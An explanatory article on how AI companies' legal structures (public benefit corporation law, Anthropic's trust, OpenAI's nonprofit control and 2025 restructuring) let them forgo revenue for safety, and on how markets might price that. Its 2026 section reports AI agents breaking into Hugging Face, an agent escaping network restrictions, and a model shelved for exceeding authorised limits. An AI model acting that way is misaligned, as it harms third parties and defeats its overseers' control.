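# Corporate structures that let AI companies give up revenue for safety, and how stock markets price them

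## What the structures are and how a share price can reflect them

Some artificial intelligence companies have legal structures that let them delay, restrict or cancel profitable products for safety. Most combine a corporate form that lets directors pursue goals besides profit with an arrangement that stops investors from choosing all of the directors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public benefit. How well such a structure holds up matters more once outside investors own the shares. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026)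 ranks this as the largest initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public) on record.

In a hypothetical case, someone must decide whether an AI company should release a finished model now or test it for six more months. Customers want the model, but safety staff have seen it do something dangerous in testing and can't yet tell how often it would. More tests would more or less settle that question, but the company would lose perhaps $1 billion in sales, and a rival may have released a similar model by then.

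In an ordinary corporation, shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and oversees the business with the aim of maximising its value to shareholders. The business judgment rule gives directors considerable freedom in pursuing that aim, because courts do not second-guess decisions they made with care and without a conflict of interest. A board that holds back a risky product can usually argue that the delay protects shareholders, who would also lose money if there were an accident.

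The stronger pressure comes from elections and takeovers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, takes its title from a mechanism that the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described. A bidder offers to buy a company, planning to raise its profits by dropping its scruples. Many shareholders may dislike the plan, but each holds so few votes that refusing would change nothing, so they sell. Directors who want to keep control expect this and drop the scruples themselves. Hart and Zingales add that many directors wrongly believe they have a legal duty to maximise share value, which leads them to do the same even without a bidder.

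If the board does wait, the cost will be hard to find in the accounts. Forgone revenue is revenue a company could have earned but chose not to, and total revenue may still rise. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Suppose the company had turned away another $1 billion in those six months (an invented figure). The accounts would still show revenue growing almost fourteenfold, with no sign of the refused sales. Falling or slowing revenue is also poor evidence of sacrifice, because it can have other causes. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and the explanations offered were OpenAI's gains, a shortage of computing capacity and cheaper open-source models. Showing that a company gave up money for safety requires evidence of the decision itself, such as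 a product it held back or a customer it refused, and some idea of what the sale would have brought in.

### Permission, appointment and protection

A corporate structure that lets an AI company give up revenue for safety has three layers, and a company can have one without the others. The first, permission, is whether the law lets directors accept less profit. The second, appointment, is who picks the directors. The third, protection, is who can remove the directors or rewrite the charter (the company's founding document) that gives them their powers.

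Directors who are merely permitted to give up revenue for safety are still chosen by investors, who can replace them. If somebody other than investors appoints them, the directors may actually want to give up that revenue, but shareholders can still vote to abolish their seats. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Anthropic's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explains how the company addresses permission, appointment and protection from shareholder votes: it is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a body of trustees (the Long-Term Benefit Trust) can elect most of its directors, and only a supermajority of stockholders can change the trustees' powers without the trustees' consent.

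### What Delaware law permits

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), and its legal permission to give up revenue for safety comes from that state's corporation law. PBCs follow the ordinary corporate rules except where sections 361 to 368 of the Delaware Code add to them. A PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter, which can be almost any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. Anthropic's is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity."

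The central duty, in Section 365(a), requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. The section sets no weight or minimum for any of the three, so a board that gave safety a little attention and then released the model could say it had balanced them.

It would be hard to prove otherwise, because section 365(b) sets a forgiving test. A balancing decision satisfies a director's duties to the company and its stockholders if it is informed and disinterested, and if at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Owning shares does not by itself make a director conflicted, so a director with a large stake in the company may vote on whether to release a product that would increase the value of that stake. Section 365(c) also limits personal liability. Delaware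 companies commonly waive damages against directors for careless decisions and cover their legal costs, but those protections generally do not apply if a director was disloyal or acted in bad faith. Under 365(c), a failure to balance, absent a conflict of interest, does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the company's charter provides that it does.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and under section 367 they must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. For a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. If an AI company is worth $1 trillion, 2% is $20 billion, while $2 million is only 0.0002% of its shares. Listing therefore gives many small investors standing that they would lack in a private company of the same size. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in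 the public benefit, so the people whom a dangerous model might harm cannot use the statute to stop its release. A PBC must give its stockholders a progress statement at least every two years, but it has to publish the statement only if its charter or bylaws require that.

Suppose two PBC boards face the laboratory's choice. One waits six months and loses $1 billion, while the other releases on Monday. If both boards studied the test results and neither had a conflict of interest, both have met their legal duties, because the statute permits the sacrifice but does not require it.

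Some scholars go further and call the form nearly redundant, because the business judgment rule already protects an ordinary board that takes other people's interests into account. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports this view and the observation that very little public litigation has tested directors on such claims. The view seems mostly right for day-to-day decisions, but the form may matter more when somebody wants to buy the company. Wilson Sonsini, the law firm where Berger and Simmerman are partners, argued in 2020 that the balancing duty may relieve the traditional pressure on directors to consider only short-term value to stockholders in a sale. Hart and Zingales also place the problem in sales of companies.

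Leaving the form used to be difficult. Before 2020 a PBC needed the approval of two-thirds of its outstanding voting stock to delete or change its benefit purpose, or to merge into a company that was not PBC. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status* (2020) explains why the legislature relaxed this: some companies had avoided the form for fear that investors would worry about their exits. Since the 2020 amendments a majority is enough, unless the company's charter sets a higher bar. Sullivan & Cromwell (2020) confirm that the change runs in both directions, so it also became easier to get in. (Entry had once required 90% of every class of shares, in 2013, and then two-thirds of the voting power from 2015.)

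The board must first propose the charter amendment, and then holders of a majority of the votes must approve it. Both steps are fairly easy if investors elect the board. If a few founders hold more than half of the votes, they can give that approval on their own unless a special term in the charter prevents it. The permission layer therefore depends heavily on the other two layers.

### Who appoints the directors, and who can undo it

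An ordinary share carries a vote and a claim on profits. A company's charter can separate the two by creating share classes, which are groups of shares with different rights. The familiar arrangement gives founders extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 14% of Meta and casts about 61% of the votes, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). A less familiar arrangement creates a class whose main or only right is to elect certain directors, with almost no claim on profits. Anthropic's trustees hold their power through such a class.

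A founder who holds a director-electing share can die or change their mind, so a trust can hold the share instead. In an ordinary trust, a trustee manages property for named beneficiaries, who can sue the trustee for mismanaging it. The trustees of a purpose trust instead pursue a stated purpose, and under the Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020) such a trust is valid without an identifiable beneficiary. Someone must still be able to enforce it, so the person who sets up the trust names an enforcer in its terms. If the terms name no one, a court appoints an enforcer. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that if the enforcers are the company and its larger stockholders, as at Anthropic, they may well sue trustees who hurt profits but are unlikely to sue trustees who approve a profitable but unsafe product.

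Concentrated votes also change which stock exchange rules apply. A controlled company is a listed company in which one holder or group has the votes to elect most directors, and Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook* sets the threshold at more than 50% of the voting power. Such a company is exempt from several Nasdaq requirements, including a majority of independent directors and an independent committee to set executives' pay. Voting control that frees founders from investors may therefore also free them from the independent directors best placed to hold them to a safety mission.

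Scholars disagree most about the protection layer. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) use the term mission guardian for a self-appointed person who can override investors to protect a company's mission. Critics usually argue that guardians will do too little, giving way because the company needs investors' money and its partners and founders have leverage. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen, but argue that guardians may also do too much, hurting both investors and their own mission. Nobody can vote guardians out, and no pay scheme can reward an aim as open-ended as the good of society. The evidence for overreach comes from only two cases, OpenAI and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's under its former parent Unilever, though both were severe.

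Fried and Reiter favour a provision that lets a large majority of investors dismiss the guardians. Anthropic calls its version a failsafe, while Fried and Reiter call it a kill switch. They acknowledge that making dismissal easier limits the harm guardians can do to investors but also makes the guardians more likely to do too little.

Legal protections also do not guard against some of the people with the most influence over a company. Employees who hold shares want the share price to rise, and they can leave. In November 2023, OpenAI employees threatened to resign en masse, which helped reverse the board's dismissal of the chief executive. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls equity-holding employees and partners "superstakeholders" and argues that AI companies have guarded against shareholders while leaving themselves open to this group. If that is correct, a board may give in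 to superstakeholders even when its charter fully protects it from shareholders.

### What a sacrifice does to the value of a share

A share is a claim on a company's future cash, and these structures could reduce that cash. The governance discount is how much less a share is worth because of who controls the company and for what purpose. A simplified calculation illustrates roughly how large it could be.

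A company that generates the same cash flow $C$ every year forever would be worth $C/r$ to investors who require a yearly return of $r$. At $r = 10\%$, that is ten years' cash flow. If there is a 5% chance each year that the directors hold back a product and lose half of that year's cash flow, after which business returns to normal, the expected loss is $0.05 \times 0.5$, or 2.5% of each year's cash flow. The company's value would also fall by 2.5%, whatever the value of $r$.

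Things look quite different if the lost business never comes back. Fried and Reiter expect rivals without guardians to rush for whatever opportunities a guarded company abandons, and customers who have built their software around a rival's model may stay there. Let $x$ be the share of cash flow that the company loses and $h$ the yearly chance of losing it (the hazard). The safe part of the cash flow, $1-x$, is worth $(1-x)C/r$. The exposed part lasts only until the directors act. Its expected size shrinks at the rate $h$, on top of the rate $r$ at which investors discount it, so it is worth $xC/(r+h)$. Adding the two parts and comparing the sum with $C/r$ gives

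$$\text{discount} = \frac{xh}{r+h}.$$

With $x = 0.5$, $h = 0.05$ and $r = 0.10$, the discount is $0.025/0.15$, or 16.7%. The yearly odds and the size of the initial loss are the same as before, but the discount is almost seven times as large because the loss lasts. So whether customers wait or leave matters to investors at least as much as how often the directors say no.

The formula assumes a single permanent loss and no growth, and both assumptions make the discount smaller. If the directors can halve the remaining business repeatedly, with the same 5% chance each year, the discount becomes $xh/(r+xh)$, or 20%. If the loss happens only once but cash flow would otherwise grow by 5% a year, the discount is 25%, because more of the value lies in the distant years, which a permanent loss affects most. The result is very sensitive to these assumptions for a company growing as fast as Anthropic.

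The right $h$ is also smaller than it may look. Ordinary companies hold back dangerous products too, for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity, so the governance discount should include only the additional chance that comes from the structure. A PBC whose investors elect every director might have an $h$ close to zero. Letting outsiders appoint directors raises $h$, and a failsafe lowers it again. The record is too short to estimate $h$ with any confidence.

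Against all this stands the revenue that a company gains because customers and staff trust it. A bank may prefer a supplier that it believes would withdraw a faulty model, and a researcher may accept lower pay to work there. Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's founders believe safety and commercial success go hand in hand. Let trust raise cash flow by a fraction $b$ in every year. The value of the company relative to an ordinary one is then

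$$(1+b)\left(1-\frac{xh}{r+h}\right).$$

In the 16.7% example, trust must raise cash flow by 20% to cancel the discount. If the loss lasts only one year, a gain of about 2.6% is enough. So a structure can raise the share price, but whether it does depends on $b$, which is even harder to observe than $h$. The two are probably linked. If customers come to think that the directors will never refuse a sale, $h$ falls to zero and much of $b$ may disappear too.

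### Three ways to measure the discount

An event study estimates the effect of news on a share price by taking the share's return and subtracting the return expected from the market's movement. Suppose a share typically moves 1.5% for every 1% move in the market. On the day the company cancels a product, the market falls 1% and the share falls 4%. The market's fall accounts for 1.5 percentage points of the share's fall, and the remaining 2.5 points are the estimated effect of the cancellation, provided no other important news came out that day.

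The method's main weakness is that it captures only surprises. Anthropic described its structure in its prospectus (Form S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public), so investors knew about it before the first trade, and no earlier exchange price exists for comparison. If the company later gave up revenue for safety, that would be news, but the fall in the share price that day would not measure the standing discount. In the example with the permanent loss, investors pay 8.3 years' cash for the company the day before the directors act, which is a governance discount of 16.7%. When the directors act, the value falls by 40%, to five years' cash.

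Comparison with similar companies avoids the need for news. An analyst divides each company's market value by its revenue or profit and checks whether the one with the unusual structure trades at a lower multiple. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, expected investors to approach Anthropic and OpenAI in this spirit, pricing them on measures such as annualised revenue instead of working out what their future cash is worth. (Aswath Damodaran is a finance professor at New York University and a well-known valuer of companies.)

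There is no similar company to compare Anthropic with. Meta also has a founder with most of the votes and might serve as a comparison for that feature alone, but its finances are very different. The Business Times puts Meta's quarterly revenue at $64.6 billion and Anthropic's at $16.8 billion. It puts Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for computing, at about $900 billion, or 13 times its annualised revenue. Small differences in growth can also outweigh the effect of a company's structure on its value. At a discount rate of 10%, a company whose cash flow grows by 6% a year for ever is worth 25% more than one growing by 5%, so misjudging growth by one percentage point causes a larger error than the entire discount in the 16.7% example. Listed PBCs are a somewhat better comparison group, although few of them resemble an AI laboratory.

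The remaining method is to read what analysts write. When Anthropic first filed for its listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* warned that PBC status might lead some investors to discount the stock. PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) scored the company's governance at 8.0 and expected the prospectus to move that score to between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard. Damodaran called the combination of PBC status and founder control "a value discounter" in a post quoted by NDTV's *Ahead Of IPO, Top Valuation Guru Says Anthropic's Share Voting Structure*.

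Statements like these are useful because they explicitly address governance. Their main weakness is that they are opinions, which may have little to do with what buyers pay. They also tend to combine different worries. Damodaran's remark covers both the public-benefit purpose and the founders' votes, and an investor could mind the votes a great deal but care very little about the purpose.

Analysts who put a number on this worry often add it to the discount rate, where it is hard to see. Raising the rate from 10% to 12.5% lowers the value of a level cash flow by exactly as much as a 5% chance, in every future year, of losing half the remaining business. An analyst who adds 2.5 points "for governance" is therefore making that forecast, knowingly or not. Damodaran objects to such adjustments in general. NDTV Profit's *'You Are Not Entitled To...'* reports that he used a cost of capital of 9.74%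 for Anthropic and told critics to challenge his business assumptions instead of arbitrarily raising the rate. Using 9.74% instead of 10% hardly matters here, since the formula's discount would be 17.0%. His readers' collective estimate of the company's value was nearer to $1 trillion than to his own $1.475 trillion. That gap, about a third, is roughly twice the discount in the example with a permanent loss, and the readers disagreed with him most about the cost of capital.

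## OpenAI: nonprofit control, the 2023 board crisis and the path to a listing

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. It had no shareholders, and its directors chose their own successors, so no investor had a say over the board. The directors' task was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity. They soon concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power this required.

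In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could offer stakes to investors and staff, and kept it under the nonprofit board's control. Under the terms announced at the time (OpenAI, 2019), every investor and employee signed an agreement that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Fried and Reiter report that investors were also warned it would be wise to think of their money as something like a donation. Microsoft still invested $1 billion, later committed up to $13 billion, and came to own 49% of the subsidiary.

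On paper, the nonprofit's control of OpenAI was about as strong as such control can be. The directors could ignore profit altogether, and investors could not appoint or remove them.

### How the profit cap worked

The 2019 terms also capped investors' returns. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. If a $10 million investment's share of the profits came to $5 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $4 billion.

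The hundredfold cap applied only to that first round. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum note, explains that OpenAI negotiated a cap with each later investor. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said in 2021 that the cap was a single-digit multiple.

The cap determined who would get the money if OpenAI became enormously profitable, but it did much less to help a board hold back a product. If a laboratory loses $1 billion by testing a model for six more months while its investors are still below their caps, they bear the loss as they would at an ordinary company. They become indifferent only once profits have passed the caps, when the nonprofit bears the loss instead.

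Even a cap that looks generous can still put investors off. Suppose a stake has a 10% chance of returning 50 times the investment, a 1% chance of returning 500 times, and otherwise returns nothing. Without a cap, the expected return is ten times the investment, and half of that comes from the 1% chance. A cap of 100 times the investment would apply in only one case out of a hundred, but it would lower the expected return by 40%, to six times. The forum note also cites press reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap doubles in about four years, and a stake below its cap can reach it only by growing faster than 20% a year.

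### November 2023

On the morning of 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outsiders were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation.

At noon the directors other than Brockman told Altman on a video call that they were dismissing him as chief executive and as a director. Fried and Reiter use press reports to reconstruct what followed. The board announced that Altman had not been consistently candid with it and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, which had only a few minutes' notice, publicly reaffirmed its partnership with OpenAI that day and privately pressed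 for Altman's return.

Thrive Capital and other investors campaigned for the same thing. A sale of employees' shares was also at stake. Bloomberg had reported in October that OpenAI was discussing the sale at a valuation of $86 billion, which would let many employees turn their shares into cash soon if the company stayed intact.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One of them answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. Under the 2019 terms, this was probably right, since every investor had agreed that they might lose their whole investment because of the mission.

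On 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff in a memo that dismissing Altman had been the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would join it, with colleagues, to lead a new AI research team. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who had taken part in Altman's dismissal and now publicly regretted it.

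The board gave in on 22 November, and Altman returned as chief executive. D'Angelo kept his seat, the other directors left, and two new ones joined. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings, and Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

### Why formal control was not enough

The directors could have kept their seats, since nobody had outvoted them or beaten them in court. But they would then have controlled a company with almost no staff, while the staff carried on the same work at Microsoft. The board had legal power over OpenAI's contracts and models, but much of the company's value lay in its employees, who were free to leave.

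Microsoft made the threat by 700 employees to resign credible, because it could offer them jobs together, which are usually hard to find, and the enormous computing power that AI researchers need. It was OpenAI's largest outside investor and, until the 2025 restructuring, its exclusive cloud supplier, according to Fortune (2025). The 2019 rules kept directors with a financial stake out of certain votes but didn't restrict employees with a financial stake, who turned out to have an effective veto. This is the clearest example of the "superstakeholders" problem that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes, although we can't tell from the employees' letter how much the money mattered. Some may have signed out of loyalty to Altman, because the board had explained so little, or because everyone else was signing.

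The crisis is limited evidence about giving up revenue for safety, because the directors dismissed Altman rather than delaying or cancelling a product. Their reasons were apparently mixed. Some thought he was commercialising products too fast and telling them too little (they learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards). Altman had also clashed with Toner over her research paper, which criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic. The board might have kept more of the staff on its side if it had refused to release a particular model and could show them alarming test results.

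Fried and Reiter consider the episode a failure even by the directors' own standards. It put investors at risk of losing everything, most of the directors lost their seats, and some of the reportedly more safety-minded researchers, including Sutskever and Murati, eventually left to start rival companies. The risk to investors is clear, but the damage to safety is harder to establish because nobody knows who would have left, or how cautious OpenAI would have been, if the board had not acted.

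### The restructuring of October 2025

In December 2024, about a year after the crisis, OpenAI proposed reducing the nonprofit's power. The subsidiary would become a PBC without a profit cap, and the nonprofit would keep a large shareholding but lose control. Money was one motive, because the Japanese investment group SoftBank had made new funding conditional on ending the capped structure. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) puts the sum at $22.5 billion. The campaign group Not For Private Gain says this first plan would have made the nonprofit an entirely separate philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety.

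OpenAI could not make the change alone. In Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, the state attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. For OpenAI, that means all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired her own financial adviser. Her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, also had authority because OpenAI operates and holds charitable assets there. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control. Negotiations over the terms remained acrimonious, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, and included a harsh letter from the attorneys general after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides. Both allowed a revised plan to proceed, with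 conditions, in late October 2025.

OpenAI renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation, and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the shares at closing, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All of them own ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares only if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which requires growth of about 16.6% a year.

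The exchange altered the outcomes in which the nonprofit gains. Let $K$ be the total that investors and staff could take under the old caps, and $T$ the total that the company eventually pays its owners. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the nonprofit received nothing until everyone had reached their caps. It would then have received $T-K$, compared with $0.26T$ under the new terms, leaving aside the warrant and any later dilution. The two amounts are equal when

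$$T = \frac{K}{1-0.26} \approx 1.35K.$$

The Foundation receives more than before if total payouts stay below that level. If they reached ten times $K$, it would receive 26% instead of 90%. So it gave up much of its claim on extremely large payouts, the case for which OpenAI had designed the cap, in return for a share of smaller ones.

The new terms also give the Foundation a financial reason to approve a profitable release. The Foundation owns 26% of the company, so a decision that lowers the company's value by $1 billion lowers the value of its stake by about $260 million. In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), Bret Taylor, who chairs the Foundation's board, announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. He presents the financial link as an advantage because the company's success pays for the Foundation's work. Fried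 and Reiter note that the same link could make directors less willing to give up profit.

### Who controls OpenAI now

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares, Class N, which lets it appoint every director and remove any of them. The other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months if holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation agree. Fried and Reiter think this power matters little, since the Foundation can immediately fill the empty seats with people it prefers. Microsoft could probably have blocked such a vote as well. If all ordinary shares carry equal votes, its 27% stake at closing was more than a third of the 74% held outside the Foundation, so the others could not reach two-thirds without it.

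The California Attorney General (2025) set out further protections in a memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, to merge or sell major assets, or to create most kinds of new shares that carry votes on directors. OpenAI's investors have no equivalent of Anthropic's failsafe. However, the Foundation's board may give up the Class N shares, so the structure is better protected against shareholders than against the Foundation's own directors.

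On safety, OpenAI Group's charter goes well beyond Delaware's balancing duty. When a decision concerns safety or security, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. In the laboratory's case, they could not count the lost $1 billion as a reason to release the model. They could still release it if they honestly believed that waiting would give a less careful rival the lead and that this would be worse for humanity. A director who wants to release a model can usually find a non-financial reason to do so.

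The strongest formal power belongs to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the Foundation's board. The committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models and, in effect, must approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can also halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The duty to consider only the mission applies to all of this work. The committee could therefore impose the six-month delay without the agreement of the chief executive or any investor.

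Its chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives all the information its directors regularly get. When the restructuring closed, the other seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, all sat on the company's board too. OpenAI says this avoids fragmented governance. It also means that the people who could overrule the company for the Foundation are mostly the people who approve the company's plans. Delaware required at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, to be off the company's board within a year of that date, but two would still be a small minority. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports Fried's view that Altman selected the current board himself.

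Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen went further and called the nonprofit's control illusory. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023 was arguably an attempt to do so, but it failed, which on balance supports his conclusion.

Supervision by the two states may partly make up for the overlap. Under the California memorandum, the company must report publicly every year on its progress toward the mission, which is more than Delaware's PBC law requires. Senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office each quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or the loss of its sole power to appoint directors. It must also pay reasonable costs for the experts who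 review such changes. Directors who sit on both boards take yearly training on their duty to put the mission before private interests. Delaware is entitled to advance notice of significant governance changes.

Anthropic's trustees face no public enforcer comparable to the attorneys general who oversee OpenAI's nonprofit. Fried and Reiter suspect that the attorneys general may lack the will, resources or political clout to act. Both offices acted in 2025, however, and the nonprofit kept the control that OpenAI had proposed to take away.

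The restructuring also lets OpenAI buy computing from other companies more freely, which should slightly reduce Microsoft's advantage in a repeat of November 2023. But Fortune also reports that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and that Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030, or until AGI arrives if that is sooner. If the board halted a major product, OpenAI would still have very large computing bills to pay. If the staff threatened to leave again, Microsoft would still be an obvious place for them to go.

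### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued over its direction in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a founding agreement with him. He dropped the case that June and brought a similar one in August. On 18 May 2026 a federal jury ruled against him. Gioino reports that former board members testified that Altman had misled them. Unless a higher court overturns the verdict, Musk's suit leaves the 2025 structure in place, with the attorneys general as the main outside check on it.

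### The pauses of 2026 and the shelved model

In the summer and autumn of 2026 OpenAI made several decisions that probably cost it money. During a security test in July, a large group of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*, its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a much broader pause, which, according to the Press Trust of India, covered all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools. Later that month Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model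 due for public release in October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is close to the hypothetical laboratory's choice, since a release was planned, test results were worrying and customers were waiting. The lost revenue is hard to estimate. GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, was already available, so OpenAI lost at most the extra business that the new model would have brought. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* that annualised revenue rose 70% in the third quarter, which included both pauses. As at Anthropic, such fast growth would hide even a large loss of revenue.

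If the Safety and Security Committee had ordered a halt against management's wishes, that would be strong evidence that the 2025 structure works. If management made the decision itself, the evidence is weaker, because an ordinary company whose agents had attacked another business might also have paused to avoid the lawsuits or new regulation that a second attack could bring. The events fit a decision by management at least as well as one by the committee, so they don't prove that the committee's veto has any force. Managers may also have withdrawn a model because they expected the committee to refuse it, in which case the veto worked without being used, and only the people involved would know.

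### The path to a listing

OpenAI is still private, so no stock price yet reflects any of this. In June, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that the company was considering a delay to hold out for a $1 trillion valuation. In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, citing safety, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). He called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" in an interview covered by Garfinkle (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*.

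The events of that summer make the safety explanation plausible, but the June report came before the attack on Hugging Face, so the wish for a higher valuation may well have played a part. The delay is also a doubtful example of a sacrifice, because OpenAI could raise money privately in the meantime. UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*, citing Reuters, reports that the company stepped up its fundraising after postponing the listing. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, told a conference on 4 November that he thought the company would probably be ready to list in 2027.

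The Foundation's Class N shares carry a majority of the votes on directors, so a listed OpenAI would presumably be a controlled company. The California memorandum would still require a majority of independent directors and fully independent audit, pay and nominations committees. Listing would make it easier for small shareholders to sue over the balancing duty, but this would help them little in suits over safety decisions, where the charter protects directors who put the mission first.

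If OpenAI lists, public investors will not be able to dismiss the directors who control it. Fried and Reiter doubt that the current directors will do anything drastic, partly because rivals have caught up and engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. They expect the risk of drastic action to grow over decades as directors and circumstances change. A buyer who agrees would assume a higher $h$ in the discount formula and offer less for the shares.

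Fried told Gioino in June that if the structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement. California would have to agree, because neither side can end the memorandum alone. Changes to the Foundation's rights would also need the consent of its board. Most of that board's members have sat on the company's board, and the Foundation's endowment depends on the company's share price. When SoftBank's money depended on a restructuring, the attorneys general let OpenAI remove the profit cap but insisted that the nonprofit stay in control. With the cap gone, any further concession to investors would probably have to reduce that control.

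## Anthropic before its listing: how the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic's seven co-founders all came from OpenAI, where Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had written most of the charter. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and added investors later, whereas Anthropic began in 2021 as a PBC with ordinary investors and then took away part of their power over the board. Willison (2026) found that in its 2021 certificate of incorporation, Anthropic promised AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions use the present wording about humanity's long-term benefit.

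### Why PBC status was not enough

Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in May 2024 that PBC status gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". He also thought Anthropic might face the same conflict as the hypothetical laboratory, between releasing early and testing longer.

Anthropic argued in its 2023 announcement of the Trust that being a public benefit corporation does not change directors' incentives, since stockholders can still remove or sue them and companies often pay them in shares. People who never deal with a company cannot bargain with it as customers and suppliers can, even if its products harm them. Economists call such harms externalities, and Anthropic expected AI to produce unusually large ones before the law caught up. The founders wanted some directors to answer to someone who did not own the company.

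The Trust was meant for extreme events and long-range questions, such as whether the company's leaders had an incentive to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first. Anthropic did not expect it to interfere in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. People could disagree about what counts as ordinary, since managers who want to release a model may well call the release commercial strategy even if a trustee worried by the test results disagrees.

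### The design of the Trust

The founders wrote an early version of the Trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for their first large funding round (Series A) in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company spent the intervening time redesigning it with outside lawyers and looking for weaknesses. When the Series C round closed in May 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create the Class T stock, which only the Trust may hold, and gave the Series C and later investors a board seat of their own.

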